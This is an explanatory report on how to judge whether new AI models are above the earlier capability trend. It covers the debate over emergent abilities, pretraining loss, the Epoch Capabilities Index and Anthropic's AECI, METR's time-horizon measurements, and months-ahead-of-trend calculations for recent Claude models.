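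*Evidence of Phase Transitions* used continuous measurements from inside small language models to address the mirage argument, and still found discontinuous behaviour. This suggests that learning can have abrupt stages, at least in small models. It does not show whether those stages are large enough to appear as jumps in a commercial system learning thousands of skills at once.

Chance can also produce a sudden rise. When two training runs differ only in their random starting values, one model may learn a general method for a task while the other never does. Suppose the share of successful runs rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as models grow. A laboratory that trains one model at each size would probably see a few failures and then a success, which would look like a jump on a chart. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern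 in small models on artificial tasks, where some series of runs looked smooth and others abrupt. Checking for it in frontier models would require repeating very expensive training runs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The mirage argument has the better evidence on tasks with exact-match marking. It probably also applies to the many coding benchmarks that run automated checks instead of comparing answers with a reference solution, because they give no partial credit either. The replies to the argument make it unsafe to assume that a finer metric will always remove the jump, so this has to be checked by computing one.

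### When all-or-nothing is the right measure

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a binary metric but gradual under a finer one. To a user, the binary metric may be the one that matters. A payroll program that gets 29 of 30 steps right still sends out the wrong payments, and an attacker who fails at the last step still doesn't get into the network.

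Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many harder coding problems. His account doesn't imply that the models' underlying progress sped up.

The right binary measure depends on how many attempts the user can make. On a 30-step task, someone who must succeed the first time has a 4% chance with the model that is 90% reliable per step. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts with the same model has a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. At 95% reliability per step, the attacker's chance rises to 91%. For an attacker who can easily retry, the large increase in danger therefore comes earlier than single-attempt scores suggest.

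A benchmark's standard for success may also differ from the user's. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI's changes to real software pass automated checks. In a March 2026 research note, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes from recent AI agents. A jump in the benchmark score means that more changes pass the checks, but the gain in acceptable work could be smaller or come later.

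An all-or-nothing score can therefore support a claim that a risk has grown without supporting a claim that progress is above the trend. The finer measure can still give early warning of a risk. A safety team that sees reliability per step rise from 90% to 95% can work out what 99% would mean before any model reaches it.

### Does a smoother measure also show a change?

The best check is a finer measure of the same task, such as the share of steps completed or the probability given to the right answer. Laboratories can usually calculate these, but they seldom include them in launch posts. In November 2026 OpenAI published a more general measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use pretraining loss, which perplexity expresses on a different scale, as a shared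 measure of progress.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on a text. A tester shows the model part of the text and records the probability it gives to the token that comes next. The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction. Every increase in the probability of the right token lowers the loss, so the metric has no pass mark that could make a small improvement look like a sudden jump.

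*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The differences are small for a single token, but they apply to every token in a long text.

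#### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend. The steep line is also based on less than a year of models from one company.

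*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones are longer on average and OpenAI did not correct for that, the record would understate progress around GPT-4o and make the later acceleration look larger. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but considers it possible.

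Even if the numbers are right, they may show OpenAI catching up rather than accelerating. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this reading, OpenAI released a backlog of ordinary improvements over several models, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

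Anthropic's figures fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and according to Techkoll, METR thinks this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Still, if both companies sped up, that would be hard to explain by OpenAI's backlog alone. The two companies used different test data, so only the slopes are comparable.

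#### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented the Anthropic curve in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists some of the figures. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds private benchmarks.

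| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A check based on loss would therefore have shown little change when reasoning models arrived.

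Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss, so two of the objections that oaoage reports are about limits. The first is that a company could shift its loss by changing its training data or the format of the test. The second is that a limit on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first objection also matters for measurement, because OpenAI's test text is its own code. Adding similar code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at much else.

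In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a break at the same time. METR offers a possible explanation as a hypothesis in a research note of December 5, which has had less review than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and improving at this can raise benchmark results while loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's models gained mainly from reasoning in one period and from pretraining in the next, the indices could rise steadily throughout.

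Task-based measures can also disagree. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, a single straight line was the best fit for one of its four metrics, an index built from WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration on other metrics was real but limited to particular ways of working.

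A change in loss is good evidence about pretraining, but an unchanged loss does little to rule out a jump. For a claim about coding or hacking, a finer-grained score on the same tasks is more relevant than loss.

### Checking a single chart

Chance alone can produce a visible gap on the chart in a launch post, which is all most readers will have. For a benchmark with *n* independent questions, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% on 100 questions this is 5 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If another model scores 60% on a separate set of 100 similar questions, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The comparison is usually more precise if both models get the same questions and the tester compares their answers question by question.

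Published error bars can be too narrow because they omit a source of uncertainty. METR's original analysis calculated time horizons from how long people took to complete tasks, and it treated those times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the error bars by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the slope of the trend was much more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon.

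A trend line can also make one explanation look more certain than the data points alone do. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, first without its trend lines and then with only public models. METR's assessment had argued that a jump alone was not the explanation. After redrawing the chart, dprkay thought a jump at Mythos followed by a somewhat steeper slope fitted the scores quite well.

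These checks take a few minutes:

- Read where the vertical axis starts. GPT-4o's 88.7% and GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU look almost the same on an axis from 0%. If the axis starts at 88%, the second bar is about three times as tall.
- Find out whether the horizontal axis shows release dates, computation or merely the order of the models. Evenly spaced bars hide the time between releases.
- Look for error bars and the number of questions and attempts. If the bars are missing, work out a rough margin from the formula above.
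- Note the guessing rate and the highest attainable score, then convert the gain to log-odds.
- Ask what counts as a pass. For a long task with no partial credit, estimate the number of steps and take the corresponding root of each score.
- Cover any trend line and see whether the dots alone suggest a break.
- Look for a finer score on the same task. If it rises smoothly, the launch may still matter to users, but the chart is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

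## Choose a scale that does not run out

Pretraining loss has no ceiling, but it did not reflect most of the gains from reasoning models, and benchmark percentages stop being useful once a test saturates. To compare models released years apart, testers need a scale that is based on actual tasks and has no maximum score. The two widely used scales of this kind are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, though both still become imprecise when testers run out of hard enough tasks.

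### How the ECI turns scores into one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. It predicts a score from the ability of the AI model and two properties of the benchmark:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the AI model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, *α*, depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is high, and models go from failing most of them to passing most of them with a small increase in capability.

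In this invented example, the new model is half a unit more capable than the old one.

| Benchmark | Difficulty *D* | Slope *α* | Old model (*C* = 2.0) | New model (*C* = 2.5) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 3 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 3.6 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 4 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| Hard | 3.0 | 3 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 13.5 |

The same half-unit gain in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points on the middle test and by fewer than 4 on the easy one. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so half a unit is roughly eleven months of progress, regardless of which test a launch post features.

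Solving the equation for capability gives *C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*, where *p* is the score. This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose the old model took only the easy and middle tests, scoring 95% and 50%, and the new model took only the hard test, scoring 18.2%. The old model's score on the middle test implies a capability of 2.0, and the new model's score implies 2.5, so the new model is more capable even though its raw score is far lower.

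This only works if someone knows how much harder the hard test is, and finding that out requires other models that have been tested on more than one of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

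Benchmark scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set his scale by the freezing and boiling points of water. Only the differences between index scores, and the ratios of those differences, are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

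### How far to trust the index

Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no benchmark data can support such a comparison. In its view, a higher score shows that a model is better but not how much better, and for some goals, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

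The objection is valid. The ECI's equal steps come from the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. If someone stretched the top of the scale and changed the curve to match, it would predict every score just as well, but a straight trend would bend upwards. Still, unlike the charts in a launch post, Epoch's convention was chosen before the launches that people now judge by it.

The assumption that one number can describe a model is easier to test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on that number accounted for about 81% of the variation in the real scores, on average. The misses followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A jump confined to one skill will therefore look smaller on the general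 index than it is. Epoch publishes a separate index for hacking.

The estimates are also least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where launch claims depend on them most. Few models do well on these tests, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the tests' difficulty. If so, the first model to do well on one may be rated too highly until others do well too. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone testing it again.

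In a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6), and o3, released seven months earlier, scores 146.8 (interval 143.9 to 148.9). The intervals overlap, so a lead of two or three points on launch day could easily disappear.

Some scores come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch limits this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, where scores appear whether they are good or bad. It can do less about companies that train their models for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

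Nobody yet knows how well the index will work once a whole generation of tests has saturated. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* pointed out that Epoch could have gathered evidence on this by including models from before 2023 and the tests used at the time.

### Compared with a plain average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which news coverage of launches often cites, is much simpler. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10%, so a gain of ten percentage points on it adds one point to the index.

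An average score can't exceed 100%, however. If each new model in the invented example were half a unit more capable than the last, the average of the three tests would go from 50% to 68%, 83%, 94% and 98%, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. Artificial Analysis deals with this by retiring old tests and adding harder ones. It has retired MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam, among others. Each new version of the index gives scores room to rise again, but scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the index is good for ranking current models but poor for measuring a trend over years.

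The average also depends on how each component test is marked. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents, a model must satisfy every requirement of a task to pass it. The contribution from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is based partly on how often a model avoids making up an answer. A model that learned to admit ignorance would gain points there without knowing more. This would help users, but few people would call it a leap in capability.

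Five of the nine test sets, with 60% of the total weight, are private, which makes it harder for companies to train on the questions.

### AECI, the version inside Anthropic

Anthropic also relies on private tests, but uses them to measure its own products. Its internal index, AECI, uses the same method as the ECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces AECI to the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic put internal and external benchmarks on one scale.

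Both indices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but o3 scores 149 on AECI and 146.8 in Epoch's table. AECI scores are therefore comparable only with other AECI scores, because switching scales could create or remove a gain of about two points without any change in the model.

Many public benchmarks are close to saturation, so the difficult tasks in the private benchmarks should make estimates for the newest models more precise. A model is less likely to have seen the private questions in training because they have never been online. Anthropic can also include research work that matters for its safety decisions but that public benchmarks cover badly.

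Outsiders can't check the fit. They can't see whether the private tasks resemble the work Anthropic trains its models to do, how hard Anthropic tried to get good results from competitors' models, or how the tests are weighted. The weighting matters because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, their method treats each benchmark as a unit, so splitting one test into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Ten internal coding tests that measured much the same thing would pull the index towards coding, where Claude models already tend to do better than their general capability predicts.

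This doesn't show that AECI exaggerates Anthropic's progress, but only someone with access could rule that out. METR had such access for its November assessment of Anthropic, which used AECI scores. But METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

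An ECI score means little to anyone who doesn't know the other scores. METR's unit is the time a skilled person would need to do a task, which is easier to understand but also easier to misinterpret.

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person took 1 hour and another took 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. These professionals start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who already knows it.

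METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*))

The task's length is *t* and the model's time horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope, *β*, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original task suite. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks, would be about 12 minutes.

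Models finish some tasks far above their time horizon and fail others well below it, so the horizon is not the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it with that common shorthand. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster, so the horizon also isn't the time an AI can work unattended.

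METR's original March 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months from 2024. Most of the tasks behind those figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR built Time Horizon 1.1, a suite with more long tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons on the new suite were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with roughly threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024.

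### Where the time scale bends

A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's about 40, so much of the rise between them fell within that easier range. Progress since o1 has been above it, which makes the recent doubling times more impressive than the early ones.

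A few tasks can also shift the whole curve. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes in the original paper, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, attributes the low figure to tasks of two to four hours, all of which the model failed. Fitting those failures pulled the curve below the model's actual success rate on shorter tasks.

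The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its slope, so the 80% horizon isn't measured separately from the 50% horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model fails them. Citing both horizons as independent signs of a jump therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

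Errors in the human times matter most for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. That would not change the doubling time. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would be a bigger problem because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

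### Mythos Preview at the edge of the suite

METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added an early version of the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The published horizons alone don't show whether Mythos Preview was a large or small advance on Claude Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, an increase that would take almost ten months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. It also lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more informative than comparing their intervals.

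The suite has few tasks this long, and METR knows less about them than about shorter ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote a month before the Mythos announcement that human times for the longest tasks are more often estimated than measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks after making it, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact number literally.

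Some analysts avoid the ceiling by estimating a model's horizon from its ECI score. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures track each other closely, and their formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own results. When Epoch launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. For the newest models, though, both methods extrapolate beyond the range in which anyone has checked the relationship.

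Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred in this way with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal research work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap is expected, since real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR warns that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to read an inferred horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence about whether capability is growing faster than before, since a scale can get the level badly wrong and still rise at the right rate.

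### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to the ceiling by extending the suite. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives new results for public models on skills that matter for automating AI research. They concluded that those skills are also "getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April, that pace would give about 41 hours by Astra's release in September. This agreement with the reported working week is encouraging, but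 the 16 hours was a lower bound from a different set of tasks.

Longer tasks are harder to calibrate. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and any who give up produce no completion time. METR therefore has to rely more on estimated times for these tasks, so the part of the scale where new models now fall is based least on measured human times.

The update also covers work that a program can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

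A pass rate of zero can't show whether the newest model came close to designing a useful evaluation. Scoring each design on a scale would help, but every score takes a researcher's time, and researchers may disagree about what counts as useful.

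## Test the model against the earlier trend

With a scale that still separates the newest models, a tester can check the claim that one of them is above the trend. The arithmetic is simple, but it involves several choices, and someone who makes them after seeing the new score can often find a version that shows a jump. The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. Choose the earlier models by a written rule before looking at the new score. The rule might be "every model that set a new record for its company since 2024".
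2. Fit a straight line to those models' scores and release dates, leaving out the new model. Otherwise the new score pulls the line towards itself and looks more ordinary than it is.
3. Find the score that the line predicts for the new model's release date and subtract it from the actual score.
4. Divide the difference by the line's slope per month. The result is the number of months ahead of trend.
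5. Attach an interval that reflects how far earlier models scattered around the line.
6. Wait for later models to show whether the distance stays about the same (a step) or keeps growing (an acceleration).

### Five months ahead

Anthropic published the figures for this calculation in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card on April 16, 2026, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to eight Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year, or 1.13 points a month.

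| Model | Points above the line | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Anthropic treated the extra point for Opus 4.7 as within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend and came two months after Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two months. Todd estimated about six from the same system card.

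Stating the result in months also avoids some disputes about the scale. Todd heard that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made its scores too high. Such a mistake can shift or stretch the scale, but stretching multiplies the distance and the slope by the same factor, so the answer in months stays the same.

AI Impacts, a research group, used a similar conversion years earlier to study abrupt advances in technology. It took a historical measure, such as the size of ships, estimated the earlier rate of progress, and calculated how many years each advance would have taken at that rate. It looked for advances equal to at least ten years of progress and classified those equal to more than a century as large. The first nuclear weapons were equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram.

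By this method, Mythos Preview was worth 0.43 years of progress at the earlier rate, far below AI Impacts' minimum. The number is small partly because scores were already rising quickly. If the trend had been only 6 points a year, the same 5.8 points would have equaled almost a full year of progress.

### How wide is the margin?

In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an interval from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 above. Applying that interval to the April distance from the line gives 3.1 to 9.7 points, or 2.7 to 8.6 months ahead. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times to get its intervals, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they reflect the choice of benchmarks and not how often an ordinary model scores several points off the line.

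For that, the standard 95% margin around a predicted score is

margin = *k* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

Here *s* is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line, *n* is the number of earlier models, *x* is the new model's date, and *x̄* is the average of the earlier dates, *xᵢ*. The multiplier *k* depends on *n* and is about 2.4 for eight models. The last term grows as the new date moves away from *x̄*, because a small error in the slope changes the prediction more there. For eight models evenly spaced over two years and a new one two months later, the margin is about three times *s*. A distance of 5.8 points is outside that margin if *s* is 1.9 points or less.

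Epoch AI's public index has enough data to try the whole procedure. Its data from September 1, 2026 have no score for Mythos Preview, but they include Claude Fable 5, released two months after Mythos Preview. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, nine Claude models raised Anthropic's best score. A line through their scores rises by 14.0 points a year, with a typical scatter of 1.3 points. Fable 5 is 4.6 points above this line, with a margin of 3.9 points, which puts it about four months ahead of trend. So the jump also appears on an index that Anthropic doesn't control, but it barely exceeds the margin and could be anywhere from under one month to about seven months.

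### One company's line or the whole frontier

All these distances compare Claude models with earlier Claude models. Epoch AI also fits a line to the models that set records for the whole field, and that line has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two lines have nearly the same slope, but the Claude line is lower. The table uses Epoch's scores to compare four Claude models with both lines.

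| Model | Release date in 2026 | Months ahead of the Claude line | Months ahead of the frontier line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 0.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 1.7 | −1.8 |

Fable 5 was four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend and less than two weeks ahead of the field's. Epoch included Fable 5 when it fitted the frontier line, contrary to the second step, but leaving it out would increase the lead over the field's trend only to about 0.6 months.

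This supports Ramez Naam's claim, made soon after the launch, that Claude was catching up with its rivals. Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale and found Mythos Preview on the frontier trend, at about 161. The line Epoch later fitted predicts 159.5 for the day Anthropic announced the model, so 161 would be a little over one month ahead. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that Naam's chart and Anthropic's use the same underlying scores, so their disagreement doesn't come from independent measurements. But Epoch's own scores also support Naam's claim, since every reasoning model that set a record on the public index before Fable 5 came from OpenAI or Google.

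Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, argues that comparing Claude models with each other is the correct method. That is right for finding out whether something changed inside Anthropic, since a frontier line can hide a sudden improvement at a company that started from behind. But the frontier line is the relevant one for a claim about how quickly the best available AI is improving, and the launch made little difference to it.

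The indices may also measure somewhat different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's AECI gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while the upper end of the public index depends more on mathematics. If so, Mythos Preview could have been well ahead of every rival at coding and long tasks but ordinary at mathematics. Todd would watch AECI more closely, because coding ability might let AI speed up its own development.

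### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic introduced a different test in the Mythos Preview system card. The test splits AECI scores over time at a chosen model, fits one line before the split and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. Anthropic used only models that raised its best score, each at its best setting, and tried the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

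The slope after the break is 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the break is placed. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an error of one point in the newest score would change the later slope by 6 points a year.

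A one-off step also raises the ratio. Suppose a company normally gains 1 point a month, and a model released two months after the last one adds an extra 6 points. The company has gained 8 points in two months, or 4 a month, so the ratio is 4, even if progress then returns to 1 point a month. If the break were four and a half months back, the same step would give a ratio of 2.3. When the newest model is the only one above the old line, the test can detect a change but can't distinguish a step from an acceleration.

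Some readers of the system card concluded that Anthropic had made over eight months of progress in two. They multiplied the two months between releases by 4.3, the top ratio and the one most sensitive to a single score, to get 8.6. The scores, read off Anthropic's chart, rose by about 8 points, which is six months of progress at 15.7 points a year or seven at 13.6. That is still a large gain for two months, and this estimate doesn't treat one interval between releases as a new trend.

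Another reason for caution is that 15.7 and 13.6 both describe Anthropic's progress up to Opus 4.6, in documents published nine days apart. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, which may explain the difference.

Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also repeated the calculation for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend at launch. This second check is useful for any launch claim, because the newest model has by definition just raised the record. Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up, but that the size of the change "varies significantly" with the data and method, and that it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

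#### Could AI assistance explain the bend?

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public. Its argument from timing is easier to check. Any AI help that sped up the work on Mythos Preview would have come mostly from older models, so the bend is little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do for research.

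Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to another part of the argument. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times, which is much closer to doubling.

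If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Greenblatt's figure implies that a roughly 5.6-fold gain in productivity would double the pace. Anthropic's figure for that gain is about 40-fold, which implies that a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt also doubts that the staff became four times as productive. According to Todd, he puts the true gain at about 1.6-fold, which Todd calculates would make progress 1.2 times as fast.

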